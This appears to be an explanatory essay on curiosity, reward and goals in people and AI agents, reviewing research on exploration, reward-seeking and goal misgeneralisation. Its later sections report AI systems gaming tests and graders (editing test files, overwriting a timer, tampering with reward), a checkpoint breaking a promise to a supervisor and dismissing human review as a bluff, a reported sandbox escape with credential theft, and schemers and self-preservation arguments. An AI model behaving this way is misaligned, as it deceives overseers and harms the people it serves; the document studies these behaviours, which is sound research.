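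One image on the way to the goals had a disk that led to a random image from a set of 50. Each of those images had two disks that led to another random image in the set and a third that led back to the main route. This part of the environment worked like a television whose channels could be changed endlessly. None of the 50 images led directly to a goal.

The researchers set the chances so that, in practice, everyone would find the same goal, but they varied its value. After excluding six of the 63 participants, they had 21 people whose goal paid 2 francs, 19 whose goal paid 3 and 17 whose goal paid 4. The 2-franc group had a reason to keep looking for something better, while the 4-franc group had already found the best reward.

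People whose goal paid less searched for longer and spent more of their time among the random images. The 2-franc group searched for about as long in later rounds as in earlier ones, although their searches kept failing. Some people in the 4-franc group also continued to visit the random images, although they could earn no more money.

Poor memory doesn't easily explain this. When the researchers later asked participants to draw the connections between images, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the dead ends to the last image before the goal. At least three-quarters of participants drew any given link.

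Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four learning algorithms that differed only in their intrinsic reward. One was rewarded for novelty, meaning images it had rarely seen, another for information gain, and a third for surprise, while the fourth had no intrinsic reward. They fitted each algorithm to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty-seeking algorithm best explained the behaviour of all three groups. It predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance.

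The 4-franc group came close to testing whether people will spend time to get useless information. But participants might have hoped to find a shorter route, which would have made exploration useful. The researchers also removed four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first round, judging that they were probably inattentive. Three of them were in the 4-franc group and might instead have been its keenest explorers, so removing them may have made the group look less curious than it was.

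The algorithms had about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers regard the winning algorithm as a summary of behaviour that may not match what happens in the mind. If the summary is roughly right, it fits badly with Nagel's view of curiosity as a desire for knowledge, because an agent seeking information gain would have lost interest once it could learn nothing more from the random images.

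In other settings, people do seem to respond to how much they are learning. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let participants move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences. Participants were more likely to stay where they were learning more. When they moved, their expected progress and the novelty of the new environment both influenced their choice.

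The tasks may account for the difference. *Novelty is not surprise*, which reports a similar experiment with a hidden reward, points out that people who know a reward exists would naturally look in places they haven't visited. If the researchers had asked for an accurate map, seeking uncertainty might have made more sense. People in the Swiss-franc experiment may therefore have sought novelty as a rough way to find money, and kept doing so after it stopped helping. In that case, novelty-seeking began as a means, even if people no longer treated it as one.

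### Asking language models whether they are curious

Language models learn from human writing, so they can describe themselves as curious whatever produces their behaviour. *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; later accepted for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. The questionnaire asks people to rate 24 statements about themselves from 1 to 7.

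On the scale for enjoying exploration, people averaged 5.03, GPT-4o 6.58 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the maximum of 7. On the scale for tolerating the stress of the unknown, people averaged 5.36 and every model scored lower. The models' answers were often unreliable. A standard measure of agreement between answers to related questions ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 for people across all six scales, but from 0.29 to about 0.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

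For this reason Wang and colleagues also used games from psychology. In one, a model filled in the missing letters of a word and then chose whether to see the answer. Models looked 70–80% of the time, compared with 37.8% for people. In another, the model chose between two windows in an imaginary submarine. The first would show a fish from a small set of possible kinds, and the second a fish from a larger set. All the models chose the second, less predictable window less often than people did.

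Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a stronger desire for knowledge than people but are more cautious. The word game resembles the test, because the answer comes too late to improve the guess. It is less clear whether the models gave up anything to see the answer. In an example prompt from the October 2025 version of the study, looking reduced the reward, but the final text doesn't include this reduction. Even if it had applied throughout, the "reward" was only a word in the prompt, and losing it would have had no effect on the model.

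The wording of the choices is another problem. In the example, the model could decline by replying "No need, I don't care." A model trained to be helpful and engaged might avoid that reply whether or not the word interests it. The game may therefore measure conversational manner as much as curiosity.

The same difficulty affects studies of ordinary conversation. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) classifies the questions that models ask users and acknowledges that its automated judge may confuse curiosity with uncertainty, elaboration or continuing the task. In its study with people, reflective and exploratory questions from a model could encourage users to stay curious, which does not require the model itself to be curious.

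Wang and colleagues also trained models to reason by asking and answering their own questions. Llama 3 8B then solved 58.5% of problems in a test of finding hidden evidence, compared with 48.3% after training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Because the training rewarded correct solutions, the result shows that asking questions is a useful means of reaching them, but it gives little evidence about whether the model wanted the answers for any other reason.

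### Skill at exploring

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025, NeurIPS) compares language models with people in the game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations of the game's 720 elements work, so random guessing rarely succeeds.

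The human data came from 29,493 people. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177. GPT-4o found 35, and most of the other models also did worse than people.

Pan and colleagues then analysed how players chose. One possible strategy is to try elements that the player has seldom used. They measured this by

uncertainty = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of attempts and t is how often the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores about 2.15 and one used nine times scores about 0.68. Another strategy is to seek empowerment, which here means making elements that lead to many others. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one.

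People used both strategies, but the models without specialised reasoning relied mainly on uncertainty. Inside such models, the researchers found signs of uncertainty in earlier layers and of empowerment in later ones. They suggest that the models settle on a choice before empowerment can influence it.

The game measures skill more than curiosity. Players were told to discover elements and scored by how many they found, so a pure reward maximiser would have tried just as hard as a player who loved discovery. The o1 model may also have benefited from lists of recipes in its training data.

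Even as measures of skill, scores can mislead, because an agent may learn a lot on an attempt that earns little. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two by calculating the best score possible with what the agent has discovered so far. They then split the agent's shortfall into two parts:

exploration gap = best possible score − best score given what the agent knows

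exploitation gap = best score given what the agent knows − its actual score

Suppose the best possible score is 15. On one attempt, an agent earns 9, which is the most it could earn with what it knows, so the whole shortfall of 6 is an exploration gap. On the next attempt, it tries a new route and earns only 3, but discovers how to earn 12. Its total shortfall rises to 12, even though its exploration gap has shrunk to 3.

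Grams and colleagues used this method in mazes and grids of rooms where agents looked for balls of different values. Most models explored poorly even though the prompt told them to gather information, and they covered much less of the larger environments. Models with stronger reasoning tended to explore better. Since the prompt supplied the aim, the models failed for lack of skill, and the results don't show what they would do without an instruction.

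### Ignoring an answer in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents investigate something useful that they did not expect to find. They placed complete solutions inside three sets of tasks. In Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, the solution was a file in the working directory. They counted a solution as discovered if it appeared in the output of an agent's command, such as a list of files, and as used if one of the agent's commands referred to it.

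The Terminal-Bench agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. The gap was wider in AppWorld, where agents handle email, calendars and other everyday apps. In 97.5% of runs there, an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the complete solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%.

A reward maximiser should have checked the solution file. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of the original tasks, and 81.7% when the researchers told it to run the file. Even if it had given the file only a one-in-ten chance of being genuine, checking would have raised its chance of success by almost four percentage points and would usually have taken only one command.

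An agent might avoid the file because using it seems like cheating. To check this, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning in the runs where they ignored the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in its reasoning in 50% of these runs, and mentioned it without any plan to use it in another 45%. It preferred its own approach in the remaining 5%, and it did not suspect a trap in any run. Written reasoning may leave out some motives, but there is little sign here that the agents refused on principle.

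Instructions made a large difference:

| What the researchers told gpt-oss-120b | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|
| The basic instructions | 23% |
| Explore the environment first | 29% |
| Explore, and investigate every file | 37% |
| The same, with a message on discovery asking it to reflect | 53% |
| Find the solution file and run it | 95% |

The main Terminal-Bench results used the third set of instructions, which required the agents to investigate every file, so those results measure obedience as well as curiosity. The agents often failed to obey. The 23% figure is a better estimate of what this agent does unprompted. But opening the file would have helped the agent succeed, so even this figure can't show whether it valued the discovery for its own sake.

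Results under other conditions suggest that skill and habit may affect whether an agent uses the solution. The same agent used it in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs with a low reasoning setting and 37% with a high one. On a set of software-repair tasks, giving the agent a file editor as well as the command line reduced its use of the solution from 17% to 11%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing out of habit before they have examined their surroundings.

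One suggested cause is that if the information an agent finds during training nearly always fits its plan, the agent learns to look for particular things and not to notice others. This matches the reply to Soares that agents learn curiosity only where it raises reward. The problem may be hard to fix, since three attempts to train the missing behaviour did not increase use of the solutions. The agents ran on open models, mostly from 2025, and newer systems may do better.

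Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, didn't help either. It had almost no effect on how often gpt-oss-120b used the solution. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that the field should stop calling this kind of variation curiosity. To count as curious, an agent would have to keep a predictive model of what it is investigating, improve that model through interaction, and use it to choose what to do next. In open-ended settings, it would also have to decide for itself what to predict. These conditions would exclude an agent that tries things at random, but not a pure reward maximiser that investigates carefully only as long as information can raise its score.

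## Whether training on reward gives a system goals, drives or habits

An engineer trains the household robot with a reward of 1 for each cup it delivers, and the robot learns to deliver cups reliably. It may have the goal of getting cups to its owner. It may want the reward, and deliver cups only to get it. Or it may have a habit of carrying whatever is on the kitchen counter to the sofa. All three robots would behave alike as long as the cups are on the counter and the owner is on the sofa. The engineer can't use the reward hypothesis to work out which robot this is, because the hypothesis is about what a reward function can express, not what training produces in the agent.

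### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods are a common way to train such a robot. The policy is a network with adjustable weights, θ, that gives every possible action a probability. After the robot acts, the method changes the weights by

change in θ = η × Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave action aₜ in situation sₜ, and Gₜ is the return from that step onwards. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π makes the action more likely, and the small number η sets the size of the move. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the method as reinforcing an action in proportion to its return.

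A policy with a single weight shows the arithmetic. At a doorway, the robot turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a weight of 0 gives even odds. It turns left, delivers the cup and gets a return of 1. For this policy, ∇ log π equals 1 minus the probability of turning left, which is 0.5. If η is also 0.5, the weight rises to 0.25 and the probability of turning left rises to 56%. A second success raises it to about 62%. A return of 0 would have changed nothing. (Practical versions subtract the return the agent usually gets, so that a disappointing action becomes less likely.)

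The method is model-free because the update doesn't use predictions of what an action will lead to. Reward enters the update only as a multiplier. The policy doesn't have to receive reward as an input, and if the engineer removes the reward after training, the robot goes on acting as before.

### Turner's argument that reward is not what the agent wants

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training an agent on reward will probably not produce a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update. Just before each press, the AI's network was probably processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen its tendency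 to act on that information. When the AI later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, because no update has strengthened a tendency to seek updates. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in bins.

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient training. This includes REINFORCE, which uses the update above, and PPO, which restricts how far one update can move the policy. The original essay also described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. The gradient changes whichever weights would make the action more likely, and these are not always the weights that produced it. The revised essay says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

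Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward does not especially favour agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people do not try to maximise their number of descendants. Proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest return, which are also raised as an objection to Turner's view, assume that the agent tries every action. This is impractical for a household robot, which would soon drive off the stairs.

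Turner's argument removes a reason to expect reward-seeking but doesn't rule it out. Turner concedes that most people would choose the enjoyment of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza they couldn't enjoy. The argument is also weaker for language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore reason about its grader early in reinforcement learning, get a high reward, and become more likely to reason that way again. Turner acknowledged in December 2025 that the original essay had overlooked this.

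### A model-free method that trains a planner

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that the argument fails even within its stated scope, because a model-free method can train a network that plans for reward. Suppose there are two levers and only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose the left lever. If someone moves the reward to the right lever after training, the network keeps choosing left, as Turner would expect.

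A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so it can take its past rewards into account. If the levers occasionally swap rewards during training, it can learn to detect a swap. After training, with its weights frozen, it responds to a new swap by choosing the wrong lever a few times and then changing to the other.

How many failures an agent should need before it switches levers depends on how often each lever gives a reward and how likely a swap is. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, with a 1% chance that someone has just swapped them. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 99, and each failure multiplies them by 9. They are 81 to 99 after two failures and 729 to 99 after three, so the third failure justifies switching.

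Gwern's example refutes the claim that model-free training can produce only fixed responses. But the recurrent network tracks reward because its designer gave it the past rewards and kept changing which lever paid. If the left lever had always paid, tracking reward would not have helped. The example also can't show whether the network pursues the reward signal or the payout the signal records, because the two always coincide.

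### Exploiting a flawed score

Language models sometimes get high scores without doing what their developers intended, for example by writing a program that contains the answers its tests expect. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some readers took it as evidence against Turner's view. In December 2025 Turner replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. An agent may exploit a flaw in how a task is scored, or it may pursue the reward signal itself, for example by overwriting the number that records its reward. A program that contains the expected answers is evidence only of the first, because an agent that wanted only to pass the tests would write it too.

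Turner cites an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gradually nudged a Claude model towards tampering with its own reward function. The model changed the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. What a model writes in its reasoning is less informative than what it does, because a sentence about getting a higher reward could express the model's main motive or just be a familiar way of talking about doing well on a task.

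The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. A participant in the discussion of Turner's reply recalled a model that was supposed to speed up a function but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. If the timer is part of the reward calculation, the model tampered with its reward. If the timer is an instrument the calculation relies on, like a camera, the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

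### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment with a video game showed that training can leave an agent's aim undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, where the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward. In training, it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in random reachable places. The agents still made their way skilfully to the end, but they often went past the coin.

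*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports an agent that trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Every level had its coin at the right-hand end, so even this much training could not distinguish an agent that sought the coin from one that sought the end.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the experiment to distinguish two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right thing, but the agent learns an aim that matches it only under training conditions.

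Varying those conditions during training helps. Di Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and the agents missed the coin less often as the share of those levels grew. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere.

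A goal of reaching the end would explain the original agents' behaviour, but so would a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. The experiment isn't evidence against reward-seeking either, because an agent that wanted reward and had learned to expect it at the end of the level would also have run past the coin.

In another game, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested agents on levels with at most three reachable chests, where a fourth key was useless, and counted the keys the agents carried. The counts suggested that agents with low scores were still competent but put too much effort into collecting keys. This resembles Sloman's observation that a subgoal can persist after the reason for it is gone, although these agents may never have represented the reason.

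Which aim an agent learns can also depend on chance. Other researchers trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a simple maze, then made them choose between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape. Agents sometimes developed different preferences even when their training differed only in its random starting point.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed a general way to predict which motives training will favour. Their behavioural selection model treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many internal tendencies. A tendency gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it.

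They apply the model to a coding agent. Its reward in each training episode is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the work. To predict how training will affect a motive, one works out what the agent would do with that motive, how much reward those actions would earn, and how much that reward would increase the motive's influence on the deployed system.

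Suppose a coding exercise has nine correct test cases and a tenth that expects a wrong answer. An agent that wants to write correct code fails the tenth, while one that wants to pass tests passes all ten. Training therefore favours the second agent, even though the developers wanted the first. If the reward model also gives higher scores to long explanations, an agent that provides them does better still.

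Mallen and Shlegeris identify three sets of motives that can earn the maximum reward. "Fitness-seekers" want high reward, or want training to select them for deployment. "Schemers" want something that will be possible only after deployment, such as long-term power, and behave well in training to reach deployment. A "kludge" is a mixture of narrower motives that together produce the best-scoring behaviour.

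The motives lead to different actions once circumstances change. Developers could honestly offer the coding agent full control over its own training inside a sealed test environment:

| What the agent wants | How it earns full reward in training | What it would probably do with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current task | It does whatever scores best | Set its reward to the maximum |
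| Selection for deployment | Scoring well gets it selected | Decline, to avoid looking unsafe |
| Power after deployment | Selection gives it the opportunity | Decline, for the same reason |
| To pass tests, please the reward model, and so on | Each motive covers part of the score | Depends on which motives the offer activates |

The offer works only if the agent believes it. An agent that suspects a trap may decline whatever it wants.

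All three sets fit the training equally well, so choosing between them depends on other considerations. A single aim such as reward applies to every task, so every task can strengthen it. Redwood Research adds that a schemer must also reason from its distant aim to the need for reward, and that this extra step might disappear if training only ever requires an agent to seek reward. But a great many distant aims would lead to scheming, which gives training more ways to produce a schemer. Narrow motives are quick to act on, but they give an agent no guidance on an unfamiliar task. Nobody has measured how much each consideration matters.

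Developers also test their systems and retrain those that misbehave. This makes an openly reward-seeking agent less likely to survive, but may favour one that hides its motives. Mallen has since stressed that the model leaves out the effect of an AI reflecting on its own motives, and that this could be the main influence on them.

### Why a mixture of motives is not a set of appetites

An agent's mixture of motives resembles an animal's appetites in some ways. Neither the animal nor the agent consults a single aim before acting, whether it is eating or seeking a high score from the reward model. Circumstances affect which motive controls behaviour. Both appetites and learned motives can also fail when the environment changes. A taste for sweetness that once led animals to energy now leads them to saccharin, and a motive to pass tests leads the coding agent to satisfy a faulty test.

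The coding agent's motive to pass tests differs from thirst in what starts and stops it. It becomes active when there are tests to pass. It doesn't grow during a week without tests, and passing one test doesn't make the agent less inclined to pass the next. The motive has no set point that passing too many tests could exceed.

In Luck and d'Inverno's terms, these are motivations of fixed strength that particular situations trigger. Some may be only habits. Keramati and Gutkin's theory suggests that an engineer could train real appetites into an agent by making its reward depend on an internal variable that runs down, but rewards for passing tests don't depend on such a variable.

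### Experiments on what models believe their graders want

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the researchers calculated

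grader gap = (rate of style f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of style f when users prefer f)

A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with users has a gap of −100. The documents have to contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

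They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. Preferences between the other parties changed much less.

In a further test, the documents implied either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

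| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint behaved differently depending on whether the grader valued honesty. Narrow reflexes, such as skipping difficult tests, can't explain this on their own. Similar evidence came from two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. After this training, the average grader gap on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader sensitivity to graders.

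Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This finding is harder to reconcile with Turner's picture of an agent whose training strengthens only thoughts about the task.

The experiment doesn't separate all three sets of motives. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that wants the grader's approval for its own sake would behave the same way as one that wants approval in order to protect some later aim. A mixture of motives could also produce these results if it included pleasing the grader and coding tasks brought out that motive. The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and a version with safety training might behave differently.

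A simpler test used the same run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the main study, describes a prompt that asks for a random odd number but includes a stray field in which a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the late checkpoint followed hints of this kind more often than the early one. The late checkpoint also followed them when the field referred to a "score" or "grade", but not a "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying whatever the field contained.

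The late checkpoint followed some hints even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned or that a human would review its reasoning. In one case it reasoned that the threat of review was probably a bluff.

Researchers disagreed about what this revealed. One argued that a schemer would avoid such an obvious giveaway, so the model more likely wanted reward directly. Another replied that developers would be unlikely to retrain a model because of a toy test, so a schemer would have little to lose by following the hint. This second researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

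Hiding the incentive also doesn't show whether a model has a narrow motive tied to that cue or a general desire for reward. *Greed Is Learned* (Che, 2026) describes models that learned to follow a visible incentive and went back to safe behaviour once it was hidden. Either motive would explain this, because even an agent that wants reward in general can't pursue an incentive it doesn't know about.

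### Whether AI systems will acquire survival drives

Animals acquired their appetites and fears through natural selection. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems are subject to natural selection too, because they meet the three conditions for it that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: they vary, new systems inherit features from old ones, and some spread more than others. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI.

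Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Developers likewise choose which AI systems to build on and release. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with its rivals. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, however. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human control.

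The analogy with dogs is weakest when an AI understands how it is being selected. A capable AI might work out what its developers are looking for and pretend to have it, which a dog can't do with its breeder. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would deceive its developers in this way only if it were already selfish, so the objection is circular.

But an AI could have an unselfish reason to deceive. If it wants cups delivered, and expects its developers to retrain it to want something else, it can protect its goal by hiding it from them. This is Omohundro's argument that some tendencies serve almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave that argument outside the scope of their paper, so their case answers Hendrycks but doesn't show that AI systems will lack a motive to preserve themselves.

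Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, makes a broader case for expecting AI systems to apply their intelligence when asked and otherwise to have no drives of their own. He argues that every ability an animal has exists because it helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. Developers, by contrast, select a network's weights for performance on tasks and do not measure the network's own survival. He adds that an AI does not need a lasting self to learn, because many copies of a system can pool what they learn, which preserves knowledge without preserving any individual.

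Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns. Reinforcement learning and commercial pressure can also produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation. Drexler calls such cases "contingent agency" and thinks developers can prevent them, because they result from design choices. He also notes that even a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play it.

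Survival affects reward whenever an agent has to keep running to earn it. The CoinRun agents were rewarded only for getting the coin, but they learned to avoid enemies because a collision ended the level. Avoiding enemies is very different from fearing retraining, since nothing in the game rewarded an agent for what happened after the level ended. But developers now train agents on tasks that take many hours, and an agent that lets itself be interrupted may never finish.

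A second reply is that customers who give an agent a week's work want it to persist with the assigned goal and get round obstacles. Drexler points out that arguments like Omohundro's apply only to systems that act on final goals, but such behaviour may be enough for the arguments to apply while the task lasts. Drexler's alternative is to divide the work among systems that plan, evaluate and carry out limited steps, with people deciding between plans. This could keep any one system from pursuing a large goal by itself, if developers accept the delays.

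Boudry returned to the subject in *What Does AI Want?*, a response to three scientists who had warned about AI that evolves. Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people because it covers both the lasting drives of animals and the narrow targets of programs. On this view, a language model only appears to deceive, since whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future spread.

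This argument is more convincing for a deployed model than for one in training. If a false statement fools the grader, the policy-gradient update makes similar statements more likely, so training can make a model more deceptive even if it has no interest in survival. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed to an incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models reportedly escaped its sandbox, stole credentials and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The reader called this functional self-preservation. The system could equally have been persisting with a task, which would support Boudry's view that it had no drive to survive, but the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

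## What would show that a system has a goal of its own

An investigator needs evidence about an agent's goals to tell whether it broke into a company's servers to finish a task or to survive. People disagree about what counts as such evidence.

Showing that a system has a goal of its own is hard partly because "its own" can mean two things. The goal can belong to the system, and not just to its designer or to an observer's description, or the system can have come up with the goal itself. When the household robot fetches a cup on request, it may really have the goal of delivering the cup, even though its owner chose that goal.

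Pursuing an assigned goal, keeping it and originating a new one therefore need separate tests. The robot pursues an assigned goal if it works towards delivering the cup. It keeps the goal if it is still doing so after an hour of interruptions and contrary requests from visitors. It originates a goal if it starts working towards an outcome nobody requested, such as getting every cup onto one shelf. Most tests of language models cover only assigned goals.

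### Three standards for having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its moves far better by assuming that it wants to capture the queen than by tracing its code. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* adopts this standard for a minimal kind of goal-directedness, in which a system seeks some state in many situations and maintains it despite disturbances. Bacteria that reliably avoid noxious substances qualify. A pocket calculator doesn't, because assuming that it wants correct answers doesn't improve our predictions. A table, which Luck and d'Inverno's scheme counted as an agent, doesn't qualify either.

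In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned Dennett's standard because it works only if the observer already knows which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about animals and chess programs, but not about a network with a trillion parameters. A theory of goals should establish whether our understanding of human goals applies to such a network, not assume it. The standard also doesn't account for systems with limited reasoning, which may pursue a goal without choosing the best actions. An observer who sees such a system make a poor move can't tell whether it lacks the goal or the skill to reach it.

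Ngo would examine how a system thinks. A strongly goal-directed system would understand that it is part of the world, consider many long plans, choose among them by their outcomes, care about effects far away and far in the future, act as a unit, and change its plan when circumstances change. Each of these traits is a matter of degree. Ngo also separates what designers selected a system to do from what the system wants. Insects can sustain a complex society without understanding that their instincts have this effect.

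In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) examines the purpose for which a system learned to produce its outputs. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to respond to an internal state partly because that state correlates with some feature of its surroundings. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers red. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but it doesn't act in this sense because it didn't learn to respond.

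Butlin objects that this theory would count AlexNet, a 2012 image-labelling program, as an agent. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when patterns in its network indicated a panda, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its answers never affected which image came next, and training compared each answer with the correct one, so AlexNet could not learn to do one thing for the sake of a later one. A reinforcement learner can learn to do this. The robot gets no reward for opening a cupboard, but it learns to open it because the cup is inside. Butlin thinks reinforcement learners are agents because they are sensitive to later effects in this way. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that a system that also searches ahead with a model of its environment may be said to act for reasons.

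By this reasoning, a language model that has only learned to predict text resembles AlexNet, because its predictions during training don't change the text it sees next. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps provides the history that Butlin requires. Awkwardly, on this view two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they have goals, if one got its weights through training and the other by accident. Butlin builds on a similar idea in biology, that a heart's function depends on natural selection.

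Others require an internal representation that guides behaviour. Ngo cites Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who define an optimiser as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about it. The weak point of this standard is the word "explicitly", and Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

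The standards classify some familiar systems differently:

| System | Does assuming a goal improve prediction? | Did it learn actions for their later effects? | Does a represented outcome guide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No |
| Hand-written chess program that searches ahead | Yes | No | Yes |
| AlexNet | Hardly | No | No |
| Model-free household robot | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
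| Model-based household robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The standards can also differ on which goal a system has. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the goal of reaching the end of the level predicted the agents' behaviour better than the goal of getting the coin. But the agents had learned to run right because this led to the coin, so on Butlin's approach they arguably failed at their goal when they ran past it. On the internal standard, the answer depends on what the agents' networks represented.

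None of the three standards requires a system to have originated its goal. Dung's fuller account comes closer to requiring this. It grades agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without human help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it, as cats acquire new preferences. Dung gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that lacks even minimal autonomy, because it acts only when prompted.

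Dung also disagrees with Butlin about what it takes to act for reasons. Dung considers planning with a model only a demanding form of goal-directedness. To act for reasons, Dung thinks, a system would need beliefs, and perhaps also the ability to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists have a way to test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome:

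1. A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food worthless, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it an injection that makes it feel ill after eating.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't discover by pressing that the food has lost its value.

A rat that was pressing the lever to get the food presses less from the start, while one that presses out of habit, because the sight of the lever triggers the movement, keeps pressing.

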